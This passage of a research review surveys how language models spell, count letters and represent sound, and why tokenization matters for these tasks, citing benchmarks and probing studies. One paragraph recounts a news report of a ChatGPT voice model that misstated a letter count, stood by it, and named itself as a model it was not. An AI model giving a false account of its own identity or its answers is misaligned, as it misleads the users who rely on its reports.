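The models, which had between 7 and 132 billion parameters, were very good at both spelling tasks. They were much worse at detecting whether a word contained a given letter, even though the correct spelling would show the answer. Most were no better than chance at picking which of two words was closer in spelling to a third. Cohere's Command-R+ scored 72.8 percentage points lower at inserting letters than at inserting words. It did better at deleting letters, with 72 percent correct.

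The results on the word tasks make it unlikely that the models misunderstood the instructions. Edman and colleagues conclude that the models have information about spelling but mostly fail to use it to manipulate text. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

Another test suggests that tokenization contributes to the difficulty with letters. Edman and colleagues repeated the letter tasks with random strings of consonants such as "fxqg". These strings are too rare for BPE to give them their own tokens, so they averaged 1.6 characters per token, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary words. The models did at least as well on the random strings as on the words in every task except joining letters into a word. If unfamiliarity were the main source of difficulty, the random strings should have been harder. The exception is consistent with tokenization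 playing a role, because some models turned the letters into a real word, such as "c q n r w" into "conquer".

### Where the letters become available

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, examined the internals of four models as the models spelled tokens. They used every lower-case token in each model's vocabulary that begins a word and has at least five letters, including fragments such as "somew". They excluded words made of several tokens because a split such as token | s would reveal the final letter. The prompt contained three worked examples, beginning with "hello : h e l l o", and then the token to spell. An answer counted as correct only if every letter was right.

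LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41 percent of its tokens correctly, while Amber-6.7B spelled only 58.86 percent. The comparison is inexact because each model spelled tokens from its own vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for LLaMA3-8B and 32,000 for Amber. The models also had different training data. All four models, including Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got the first letter right more than 94 percent of the time. Accuracy fell with each later position but stayed above 70 percent through the fifth letter. Longer tokens were not much harder to spell in full than shorter ones.

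Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes to predict each of the first five letters from a token's embedding. For the three models with large vocabularies, the probes identified the first letter more than 80 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell with each later letter, faster than the models' own spelling accuracy did. The probes did poorly on Amber's embeddings even for the first letter.

These results are compatible with the earlier probes, because an embedding can indicate that a token contains a "k" without indicating where. They also don't mean that the model lacks the later letters, because the layers above can use the embedding to identify the token and look up letters stored in their own weights.

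To find out where this happens, Hiraoka and Inui probed every layer at the position just before each letter. For the third letter of "token", the model was given "token : t o", and the probe predicted "k" from the hidden state at the "o". In the three models with large vocabularies, accuracy was fairly high in the early layers, dropped in the middle, and then rose sharply at what they call the breakthrough layer. In LLaMA3-8B, this layer was about 45 percent of the way through the network. Amber also improved in its later layers, but less sharply. The early accuracy may partly come from the letters already written, since "t o" narrows down what can follow. By the last layers, the probes were about as accurate as the models' answers, as expected, since the final hidden state determines the next letter.

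The breakthrough seems to occur when the model retrieves information from the token it is spelling. In every model except Amber, attention to that token peaked at the breakthrough layer. Separating the letters with slashes instead of spaces left the breakthrough at about the same depth.

To test which neurons (single units in the feed-forward blocks) LLaMA3-8B relies on for spelling, Hiraoka and Inui switched off the 100 most influential ones for each letter position. Accuracy fell only slightly for the first two letters but much more for the third and later ones, so the model depends on particular neurons to produce the later letters.

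Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Spelling Miracle*, also found an advantage for first letters. They trained Pythia models on questions about 200 words, just enough to teach the format, then asked whether other words contained a given string. They set aside strings that were among the word's own tokens, since a model can answer those by matching tokens. In words without prefixes or suffixes, the 1-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.97 for first letters, but 0.77 for single letters in the middle and 0.79 for last letters. Edman and colleagues suggest that acronyms and alliteration make the beginnings of words more useful for models to learn.

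The same model was also better at identifying parts that contribute to a word's meaning than arbitrary sequences of the same length. It scored 0.91 when a four-letter string in the middle of a word was its root, compared with 0.78 for other four-letter strings in the middle of words with prefixes or suffixes.

### Rhymes and syllables

A model trained only on text has to infer how words sound from written evidence. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Disen Liao and Freda Shi use linear probes to test for information about rhyme, pronunciation and syllable count. The rhyme test used 200 rhyming word pairs whose last three letters differ, such as "night" and "kite", and 200 pairs that don't rhyme. The best probe of Llama 3.1 8B was right 79.8 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random vectors. Information about sound was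 usually easiest to extract from layers between 20 and 60 percent of the way through a model.

To test whether token boundaries matter, Liao and Shi defined the *syllabification–tokenization alignment distance* (STAD):

STAD = (1/n) Σ |bᵢ − cᵢ|

The distance is the share of gaps between a word's letters where the token and syllable boundaries differ. In the formula, n is the number of gaps, bᵢ is 1 if a token boundary falls at gap i and 0 if not, and cᵢ is defined the same way for syllable boundaries. Llama 3 splits "musical" into mus | ical, but the word's syllables are mu-si-cal, so the boundaries differ at three of the six gaps and the distance is 0.5. For "hothouse", the toy tokenizer puts boundaries after the second, fourth and sixth letters, but the syllable boundary comes after the third. They differ at four of the seven gaps, so the distance is 0.57.

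Liao and Shi compared aligned words, which have a distance of zero, with misaligned words, which have a distance above 0.25. They scored the syllable probes by R², the share of variation a probe explains, where 1 is perfect. At 20 percent of Llama 3.1's depth, R² was 0.936 for aligned words and 0.783 for misaligned ones. Most of the other models showed a similar gap.

However, better syllable counts for aligned words are weak evidence that the model represents their sound better. If the distance is zero, the word has exactly as many tokens as syllables, so a probe can find the number of syllables by counting tokens. The results for BERT, an older Google model, suggest that this happened. For aligned words, its syllable probe reached an R² of 0.999 on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed the word. These embeddings include each token's position, so a probe can work out the number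 of tokens from them.

This shortcut is less available for predicting pronunciation, where the differences were smaller. At 60 percent of the way through Llama 3.1's layers, R² was 0.387 for aligned words and 0.349 for misaligned ones. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model showed no clear difference. Liao and Shi describe most of their analyses as correlational, and other differences between the two groups of words could contribute to these results.

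In their other experiment, they changed the tokens directly by inserting slashes between the letters, so that "boy" became b | / | o | / | y, and repeated the rhyme test. The probe's accuracy rose from 66.2 to 79.1 percent at 60 percent of GPT-2's depth, and from 79.8 to 85.1 percent at 20 percent of Llama 3.1's depth. It rose for most of the other models too. Separating the letters made information about rhyme easier to read from the hidden states, even though it made the text look unusual.

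But when they asked models directly whether two words rhyme, adding slashes did not reliably improve the answers. As with the editing tasks in CUTE, the models had information that they didn't use well. Liao and Shi improved Llama 3.1's answers on all three tasks by training it on 1,200 examples about pronunciation, mixed with ordinary conversations.

### Recalling letters and reading them

A language model that receives a word as one token has to recall the word's letters from its weights, much as a person recalls the spelling of a word they hear rather than see in print. A model "knows the spelling" of a token if it can retrieve the letters this way.

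Liu and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained the largest of Google's T5 models on 10,000 spelled-out words and tested it on others. When they trained only the part that writes the answer, it correctly spelled 65 percent of rare words and 66 percent of the most common ones. Training the whole model raised the score on rare words to 90 percent, but on common words only to 68 percent. T5's tokenizer breaks most rare words into pieces, and many of these pieces also occurred in the training words. It keeps 87 percent of the most common words whole, so the training provided no information about their letters. If the model had learned a general method for reading the letters inside a token, its score on common words should have risen much more.

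The errors also look like memory errors. Liu and colleagues built image generators that used T5 to encode the prompt, and asked for pictures of signs with a given word. For irregular verbs, the generators added a regular ending in 11 percent of the pictures, such as "fighted" for "fought". They evidently combined the verb's meaning with the usual rule for the past tense. They also misspelled at least 10 percent of common words in all four attempts. Generators that used the byte-level ByT5 never added the false endings, and never misspelled a common word in all four attempts.

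A model can nevertheless memorize the spelling of almost its entire vocabulary. With 20 examples in the prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM correctly spelled about 99 percent or more of English words, both common and rare. In Thai, it spelled only 63 percent correctly.

Being able to recall letters in a fixed order doesn't make every letter equally easy to use. Most people can recite the alphabet, but few can immediately name the letter four places before "r". Hiraoka and Inui likewise argue that models learn to spell words forwards as a separate task, and that success at it doesn't extend to tasks such as spelling backwards or inserting letters.

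Once a model has written "t o k e n", each letter is a separate token in its input, and the model can attend to each one individually. The CUTE prompts gave models little opportunity to spell out the original word first, because they ended with "Answer:" and an opening quotation mark, after which a model would normally begin the edited word at once. The low scores show that models were bad at recalling and editing the letters in one step, but the same models might have done better if they had written the letters out first.

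## Counting the letters in a word

"How many r's are in strawberry?" is probably the best-known question that language models have got wrong. The answer is three, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* recounts that even the largest models used to answer two. Tokenization is the usual explanation, but models can spell most of their tokens correctly, so the mistake could also be in the counting.

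### The steps of the task

To answer the question, a model has to retrieve the spelling of "strawberry", find the letters that match "r", keep a tally and state the total. GPT-4o receives the word as st | raw | berry, as Fu, Ferrando and colleagues note in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024). The total is the sum of the r's in the three tokens:

0 + 1 + 2 = 3

Tokenization mostly harms the retrieval step. To count the "r"s in "strawberry", the model has to retrieve that "raw" has one and "berry" has two, not only that both tokens contain the letter. A model that represents only which letters a token contains would count one "r" for "berry" and arrive at two, the famous wrong answer. So would a model that counted the tokens containing an "r".

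Once the letters are available, matching them to the target letter is easy. Tokenization has a mixed effect on the tally. If each letter of "strawberry" were a token, the model would add ten terms, each an easily determined 0 or 1. With st | raw | berry, it adds only three, but it has to recall how many times the target letter occurs in each token. The split shouldn't affect how the model states the total, though a model can still give a wrong answer when its hidden states contain the right count.

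If a model answers with just a number, it has to complete all of these steps in its hidden states before it writes anything. If it writes out the letters first, it can number the r's as it goes. Models perform very differently in these two cases.

### The dispute in 2024

Fu and colleagues tested eight models on 10,000 words drawn at random from a list of about 333,000. The models had to count how many times each letter appeared in a word, and one wrong count made the whole word wrong. GPT-4o got 17 percent of the words wrong, and most of the models got more than half wrong.

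The table gives Spearman correlations between the errors and several properties of the words. These correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. "Repeated letters" is the number of letters in a word minus the number of distinct letters, so the value for "strawberry" is 2.

| Property | Range across eight models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the word | −0.05 to 0.02 | −0.05 |
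| Average frequency of its tokens | −0.15 to −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Repeated letters | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.50 |

Fu and colleagues found that the frequency of a word or its tokens made almost no difference to how often models miscounted its letters. If the models miscounted because they hadn't learned the spelling of rare words and tokens, they should have made more errors on those. Errors rose sharply when a letter occurred more than once, and the models then usually counted too few. They rarely reported letters that weren't in the word. The researchers concluded that the models could recognize letters but couldn't count them, and that tokenization was not the main problem.

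Fu and colleagues also compared letters that occur twice in the same token with letters that occur once in each of two tokens. The error rates were similar, so a token boundary between the two letters made little difference. However, the letters are hidden inside tokens in both cases, so this doesn't show how the models would do with visible letters. A model that recalled which letters a token contains, but not how many of each, would produce much the same pattern. They acknowledge this possibility, using "berry" as an example. They also suggest that models may tend to answer 0 or 1 because most letters of the alphabet appear zero times or once in most words.

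The answer format also made the task harder. The models had to write each letter once, followed by its total, so at the first "r" of "strawberry" a model had to write 3 before writing any of the later letters. The worked example in the prompt was "strawberry", and as printed in the paper it leaves out the "t", which may have caused some extra errors.

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested whether tokenization explains letter-counting errors. They asked GPT-4o and eight open models how often a letter occurs in each of 500 words. GPT-4o was right 82.4 percent of the time, and the open models between 27.2 and 60.8 percent. When they fed in each word as single-letter tokens, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. They also tried putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, but none of these separators helped every model.

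In these tests the letters were already in the input, so failure to retrieve them can't explain the remaining errors. But the models had learned from words in their usual tokens, and may have been bad at using words in a form that was rare in their training. Xu and Ma thought this unlikely, because the same models could still judge whether a film review was positive when given it letter by letter. That task only requires a model to recognize the words, though, not to keep track of individual letters.

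Xu and Ma also tested a theoretical argument that the length of a transformer's embeddings limits how well it can count, which would make words with many distinct letters harder. The number of distinct letters had no clear effect on the accuracy of GPT-4o or Llama 3, but accuracy dropped once words reached about ten letters in total.

### Counting letters and finding their positions

Other researchers concluded around the same time that tokenization was crucial. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) tried to settle the question without altering any words, because adding dashes or spaces makes the input longer and less like the text models learned from. They sampled 175,000 strings from a collection of training text, balanced across lengths from 4 to 10 characters. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and told them to answer with only a number.

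The benchmark has two counting tasks and two position tasks. The easiest is counting one letter, as in the strawberry question, which the models got right 77.3 percent of the time on average. They averaged 48.0 percent when counting the distinct letters in a word, 43.6 percent when giving the position of a letter's first occurrence, and 32.4 percent when giving the position of its last. GPT-4o scored 89.5, 65.5, 64.7 and 63.1 percent on the same tasks, in that order.

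Uzan and Pinter then correlated correct answers with properties of each word. A negative figure means accuracy fell as the property increased. Each cell gives the average of the seven models, with GPT-4o's figure in brackets.

| Property | Counting a letter | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | −0.31 (−0.34) | −0.31 (−0.17) | 0.07 (−0.13) |
| Word length | −0.21 (−0.10) | −0.19 (−0.14) | −0.19 (−0.18) |
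| Number of tokens | −0.05 (0.01) | 0.00 (0.06) | −0.04 (0.02) |
| Letters per token | −0.14 (−0.08) | −0.16 (−0.16) | −0.13 (−0.19) |
| Length of the token containing the letter | – | −0.23 (−0.25) | −0.15 (−0.26) |

The true count was the best predictor of counting accuracy, while the number of tokens had almost no relationship with accuracy. Even the true count explains only about 12 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's results, so most of what made a word difficult is still unexplained.

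Tokens matter more for finding a letter's position than for counting letters. GPT-4o became less accurate as the token containing the letter got longer, and that token's length was the best predictor of its errors on both position tasks. The same was true of only one other model on each task. The difference between counting and finding positions makes sense because a model can count the w's in st | raw | berry without knowing where "w" comes in "raw" or how many letters come before "raw", but it needs both facts to find the position of the "w".

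The results suggest that some models, when asked to count the distinct letters in a word, reported its length instead. GPT-4o mini and two Llama models did much better on words in which most letters are different, with correlations of about 0.65. Reporting the length would produce this pattern, because a word's length equals its number of distinct letters when no letter repeats.

A model could also beat chance on a counting test without counting. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which long words predicted high counts, because a letter can only occur three times in a fairly long word. Even after the words were balanced by length, the letter in the question was a clue, since about half of the questions with an answer of three asked about "e". Repeats were a clue too, because a word with no repeated letters can only give a count of one. A test therefore needs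 to control for the letter and the number of repeats as well as the length.

### Tokenization or counting

One way to separate the two explanations is to have models count things that tokenization doesn't hide. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this as part of a larger benchmark of ten tasks, with 35,927 questions in English, Chinese and Korean. Five tasks treat units such as words or Chinese characters as wholes, such as sorting sentences by length. The other five concern what is inside the units, and include solving spelling riddles and recognizing characters drawn as a grid of dots. Native speakers averaged 89.2 percent across the ten tasks, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 65.6 percent.

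Two of the tasks make a useful comparison. In one, the model counts how often a unit occurs in a text, and in the other, it counts the parts of a unit, which are letters in English, radicals in Chinese and jamo (the letters that make up a syllable block) in Korean. The scores are percentages pooled across the three languages.

| | Whole units in a text | Parts of a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 89.1 | 98.2 |
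| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 77.7 |
| o3 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.6 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.1 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.3 | 40.5 |

The last three models, which don't reason at length before answering, often miscounted even whole units. Hidden letters can't explain those errors. The three reasoning models above them counted whole units better than people but were well behind on parts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, scored 31 points higher than V3 on whole units but only 4 points higher on parts. Once a model can count reliably, its main difficulty seems to be telling what is inside the units.

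Zhao and colleagues attribute the low scores on parts to "tokenizer blindness", but they did not vary the tokenizer, and counting radicals or jamo also requires knowing how Chinese and Korean writing works. Across all the tasks, o3 scored 86.7 percent in English, 69.1 percent in Chinese and 67.8 percent in Korean, so scores for counting English letters may well be higher than the pooled figures.

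*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also examines counting alone. It studies models' failure to count repeated tokens. Each token is a separate unit in the input, so the model doesn't have to recall any spelling.

The best recent evidence for a role of tokenization comes from a related task, counting all the letters in a word. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on English words and random strings of the same lengths. As with the random consonants in CUTE, the random strings had shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 characters compared with 3.2 for the English words. Across this task and five others, 25 of 197 comparisons between the two kinds of input showed a significant difference. The random strings were easier in 23 of those 25, so unfamiliarity was again not the main problem.

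They also report that accuracy on English words, without reasoning, fell from 97.7 percent for single-token words to 46.2 percent for words of six or more tokens. This is less informative than the comparison at equal length, because words with more tokens are usually longer. They note that random strings did better than English words with the same number of tokens, but those strings would generally have been shorter.

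The models were right about 43 of the 44 single-token words, even though they received no letters for words such as "terminal". They may have learned the lengths of common words as facts and so not needed to count. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines what happens inside models when they miscount, likewise found that models tend to count letters better in words with fewer tokens. *CharBench* found almost no such relationship, so the effect may depend on which words and models researchers test.

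*Spelling Bee Embeddings* takes a more direct approach, giving a model the spelling without changing the tokens. It compares two models of about 800 million parameters, trained on the same data in the same order, one with spelling added to its embeddings and one without. Asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the model without spelling answered two and the other answered three. On 2,450 counting questions, adding spelling raised accuracy from 12.6 to 27.4 percent. The lack of spelling information therefore caused some of the errors, but the model with spelling still got almost three quarters of the questions wrong. Both models were far smaller than commercial ones, which may have less trouble with spelling and counting.

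When models answer without any working, this evidence suggests that counting is a larger weakness than recalling the letters. Errors increase with the number of repeats, persist when the letters are visible, and also occur when models count whole words. Tokenization makes the task harder because the model has to recall the letters, and it probably accounts for a larger share of the errors on questions about a letter's position.

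### Writing the letters out and running code

Models make far fewer counting errors when they can work through the problem in writing. When Xu and Ma asked GPT-4o to reason before answering, its accuracy approached 100 percent on all four of their tasks, which included counting a word's letters and its distinct letters. The open models also improved. These gains don't show which step had been failing, because writing "s, t, r (1), a, w, b, e, r (2), r (3), y" both makes the letters visible and keeps the tally.

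Running code avoids both problems. The Python program `"strawberry".count("r")` works on characters, so tokenization has no effect on the count. The model does not need to recall the spelling, because it can copy the word into the program by writing the same tokens it received. Xu and Ma found that models specialized for programming solved the counting tasks when asked for Python code, but did no better than general models when asked the same questions in ordinary language.

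Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on questions about how often a letter occurs in a word, with written reasoning in the sample answers. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 34.6 to 70.4 percent, but its accuracy at counting distinct letters fell from 57.8 to 35.0 percent, so it hadn't learned a general method for working with letters.

Reasoning does not help every model or every task. In *TASE*, a prompt to think step by step raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average from 12.8 to 18.5 percent but made almost no difference to Doubao-lite, a small ByteDance model. Larni and colleagues found that switching on reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score for recognizing palindromes from 95.2 to 88.6 percent when the model was given four worked examples.

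Long texts are harder still. Larni and colleagues gave models documents of 200 to 500 words and asked for the text between two character positions. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning on, scored highest at 6.75 percent. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters, which is a lot to write out and number one by one. Larni and colleagues recommend ordinary software for tasks like this. The models they tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

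### Where the newest models stand

By late 2025, the leading models answered the strawberry question correctly. This is weak evidence that they could count letters, because people had discussed the question online for more than a year, and a model could have learned the answer "three" from its training text. *Spelling Bee Embeddings* presents screenshots from 7 January 2026 as evidence that companies had also deliberately trained their models on the question.

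Altered and invented words are a better test, because a model can't have memorized the answers. The same paper shows errors that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini made on 16 November 2025. Gemini miscounted when the researchers misspelled "strawberry" with an extra "r" and added a distracting remark in brackets. Other examples use misspelled or made-up words. The researchers say such failures were not hard to find, but they selected these from a handful of attempts and give no error rate. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

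Viral failures are also anecdotes, and it can be unclear which model produced them. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video from September 2026 in which ChatGPT's voice mode gives three as the number of e's in "seventeen". It then spells the word correctly, "S-e-v-e-n-t-e-e-n", but repeats the answer three instead of four. The chatbot identified its model as GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee replied that an older voice model, GPT-Live-1, had answered without passing the question to a stronger one. The clip is therefore not evidence about GPT-6, but it illustrates that a model can spell out a word correctly and still miscount its letters.

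The closest thing to a systematic test of the newest models is *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of simple questions that Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published in November 2026. They tested 18 models without code or other tools. They don't report letter counting separately, but their category for mathematical and algorithmic tasks includes reversing and editing strings, sorting, simple arithmetic and following rules about symbols. They kept only questions that at least one model in a panel of slightly older models had answered wrongly, so the test is harder than a random sample of such questions.

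Under their main score, a model gets a question group right only if it answers all four similar versions of the question correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The table shows the percentage of question groups in this category that models got right at their lowest and highest tested levels of reasoning.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 | 98.3 |
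| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2.2 | 69.6 |

With enough reasoning, the best models almost never fail these tasks. Astra needed very little, averaging 204 tokens per question across the whole benchmark at its highest reasoning level and 14 at its lowest. Even its lower score is better than it looks, because a model that was right 96.6 percent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right about 57 percent of the time if its errors were spread evenly.

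Reasoning matters particularly for string tasks. Across the 18 models, more reasoning raised the strict score for reordering, reversing and editing strings by an average of 26 points. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote no reasoning at its lowest reasoning level and scored 2.2 percent, which suggests that answering without reasoning is still difficult for some recent models.

People make mistakes on these tasks too. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each original question using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of the four left out a letter or added one.

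The smallest models sometimes failed at the last step. Kelly and colleagues used another model to classify the wrong answers, and it classified 132 as mistakes in carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of those, the step-by-step work reached the correct result, but the final answer was different.

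## A correct count that does not reach the answer

Some small models reach the right result in their written working and then give a different answer. Several studies from 2026 describe a similar failure in models that answer without any working. A probe predicts the correct count from the hidden states, but the model outputs another number. If a model really has the correct count at that point, tokenization hasn't stopped it from counting the letters, and the error must come from a later step.

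### Letter counts in the hidden states

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Ayan Datta and colleagues examined LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer, so each model had to count in a single pass through its layers.

The test's 10,000 prompts were balanced so that the correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Guessing would therefore score about 33 percent. The base models scored close to that, and most instruction-tuned models scored about 40 percent. The Qwen and Gemma base models answered "1" to nearly everything, which is often right for ordinary words but was right only a third of the time in this test. The LLaMA models spread their answers about evenly over the three numbers.

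Datta and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the counts, with a separate probe for every letter at every layer. Each probe multiplies a hidden state h by a weight matrix W and predicts the count with the highest score in z = Wh. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Hidden state | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each token of the word | Count in that token | Above 90% in the early layers |
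| Last token of the word | Count in the whole word | Above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Count in the whole word | Below 80% |

The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, so the probes' lower accuracy there suggests that some of the information doesn't reach that token. In the other models, probes at the word's last token were also more than 80 percent accurate at most layers. These probes could recover the correct count even when the model's answer was wrong.

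These accuracies are averages over all letters, and some letters are easier than others. For a letter that rarely repeats, such as "q", a probe may only have to choose between zero and one, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The figure for single tokens may also overstate how well the probe counts, because most tokens don't contain any given letter and a probe could often be right by predicting zero.

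### The last layers

To find out where the answers go wrong, Datta and colleagues compared the scores, or logits, that the model gives to different counts. Their main measure is the logit difference:

Δ = L(correct count) − average of L(t) for t in T

L is a token's logit, and T contains the two most probable wrong tokens, which are usually the other two counts. A positive Δ is taken to mean that the model prefers the correct answer, but a wrong answer can still have the highest logit. For example, if the correct count is 2 and the logits for 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 5 and 2, then Δ = 5 − (6 + 2)/2 = 1, although the model would answer 1.

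To measure suppression, they used the gap between two probabilities instead:

Δₚ = P(model's answer) − P(correct count)

They used the logit lens to track this gap through the layers on about 100 prompts that the model had answered incorrectly. The table shows how many percentage points each late component added to the gap on average, though the figures varied a lot between prompts.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA3.2-3B |
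|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, second-to-last layer | 4 | Negligible |
| Attention, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| Feed-forward block, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

"Suppression" may be too strong. The gap grows if the correct count loses probability, but also if the wrong answer gains probability while the correct count stays the same. Because all of these prompts ended in a wrong answer, the gap had to be positive by the last layer. A model that never had the correct count and settled on "1" at the end would show much the same pattern.

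Datta and colleagues found some further support by patching activations between pairs of prompts, such as one about the a's in "apple" and one about the a's in "ada". They found no attention head that specialized in carrying information about letters to the end of the prompt. Copying in the output of one late head in Qwen2.5-3B consistently lowered the correct answer's score, so at least one component seems to suppress that answer. They found similar patterns in the larger and instruction-tuned models.

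### Whether the model or the probe does the counting

Datta and colleagues conclude that models "frequently compute the correct answer internally". Their probe results support a weaker claim, because a probe can do part of the computation itself.

One part is selecting which letter to count. A model has to do this from the question, but a probe trained only on "r" has the choice built in. If the hidden state at the end of "strawberry" contained a general summary of the word's spelling, one probe could extract the number of r's and another the number of s's, even if the model had not selected either letter.

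The probe can also do the adding. Suppose that after the model reads st | raw | berry, its hidden state holds the number of r's in each token as three separate entries, 0, 1 and 2. A linear probe could weight the entries equally and output 3, even though the model never added them.

Datta and colleagues did not use control tasks, which test whether a probe can learn arbitrary labels. They argue in an appendix that their design already rules out memorization because no word in the test set appears in the training set, the token numbers don't reveal the letters, and a single linear layer has little capacity to memorize.

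This is a good reason to think that the probes did not memorize whole words. A better objection to the study is that they may combine clues. A probe trained on "blueberry" might learn that the token "berry" adds two r's, and apply this to "strawberry". Related words can also help. When Itzhak and Levy removed them from the training set of their spelling probe, its accuracy fell by about half. Word length is another clue, as it can be for a model taking a counting test. A control task with random labels wouldn't detect all of these shortcuts.

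### Counting whole words

Errors in counting repeated words can't come from letters hidden inside tokens. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Sohan Venkatesh gave five instruction-tuned models a list of ten copies of "apple", each a single token, and asked how many times the word appeared. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly.

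Linear probes predicted the number of copies almost perfectly, even in the models that failed. In Llama-3.2-1B, they explained more than 99 percent of the variation from the first layer onwards. But Venkatesh trained the probes on only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 copies, and each extra copy made the prompt one token longer, so they could have predicted the count from the prompt's length. A transformer has to keep track of word order, so its hidden states probably contain information about position whether or not it counts anything.

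Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to feed-forward blocks 85 to 93 percent of the way through the three models that failed. For each model, the table shows which number scored highest on the logit lens before and after the layer containing that block.

| Copies in the list | Llama 1B, before | Llama 1B, after | Llama 3B, before | Llama 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
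| 10 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 14 |

Venkatesh describes the block as overwriting a correct count, but in the smaller model it replaced one wrong number with another. Before the layer, 12 scored highest regardless of the list's length. In the larger model, 10 scored highest for lists of ten, eleven and twelve copies, which is correct for only the first of these.

Switching off the block in Llama-3.2-1B didn't correct any of its wrong answers. The evidence from Llama-3.2-3B is stronger. When Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average output on lists of different words, the model answered 9, 11, 11 and 13 for lists of 9, 10, 11 and 12 copies. With 15 copies, it still answered 14. So for the shorter lists, the rest of the network apparently had a nearly correct count that the block normally overrode.

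The format of the list also affected the answer. Llama-3.2-3B gave the correct count when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words. Llama-3.2-1B gave the correct count for ten copies of "1" or "0", but answered 8 for ten copies of "apple", "cat" or "X". It seems to have learned to associate a list of repeated words with a particular answer.

Larger models make similar errors on lists of different words. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tested seven instruction-tuned models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on lists of 3 to 15 items. Qwen2.5-32B answered correctly for every list of ten common words but for only 5 percent of lists of eleven, where it tended to answer 12. More tokens did not make the task harder. All seven models did better on random strings, which had about four times as many tokens per item, though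 the strings may also have been easier to tell apart.

Ait Hou and colleagues show that a probe will often be right when a model is wrong simply because the probe is more accurate. OLMo 2-32B was right about 30.2 percent of the lists of common words, and a probe of its last layer was right about 96.2 percent. If the two were unrelated, the probe would be right and the model wrong in about this share of cases:

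0.962 × (1 − 0.302) = 67 percent

The actual figure was 66.5 percent. The same reasoning applies to the letter-counting models, which did little better than chance.

A better test is the probe's accuracy on only the lists the model miscounted. For these lists, probes predicted the correct count 85 to 96 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. Probes trained to predict the model's own answer were right only 40 to 76 percent of the time. The correct count was therefore easier to predict from the last hidden state than the number the model was about to output. But longer lists usually have more tokens, so these probes may also have used length. And when Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of up to 10 words, it predicted about 10 for every longer list.

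They also tried to correct the errors by reversing and halving the output of a late feed-forward block. This corrected about 20 percent of Qwen2.5-32B's errors on odd-length lists but only 5.5 percent of Gemma 2-27B's, although both models tended to answer with a nearby even number. In Qwen, the change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. By contrast, requiring both models to enumerate the items before answering raised their accuracy to between 98 and 100 percent.

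### Whether models use the count that probes find

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) proposes that models represent the count in a form that their output layer can't use. A transformer scores each possible next token by multiplying its final hidden state by that token's row of weights. If the hidden state changes with the count in a direction at right angles to the rows for the digits, those changes don't affect the digits' scores.

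Garcia measured the angles between the count directions and the number rows in several models. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. In Qwen3-8B, the average cosine was at most 0.032 at any layer, roughly what one would expect for random directions. The direction for a feature that the model does use to choose its next token had a cosine of about 0.1.

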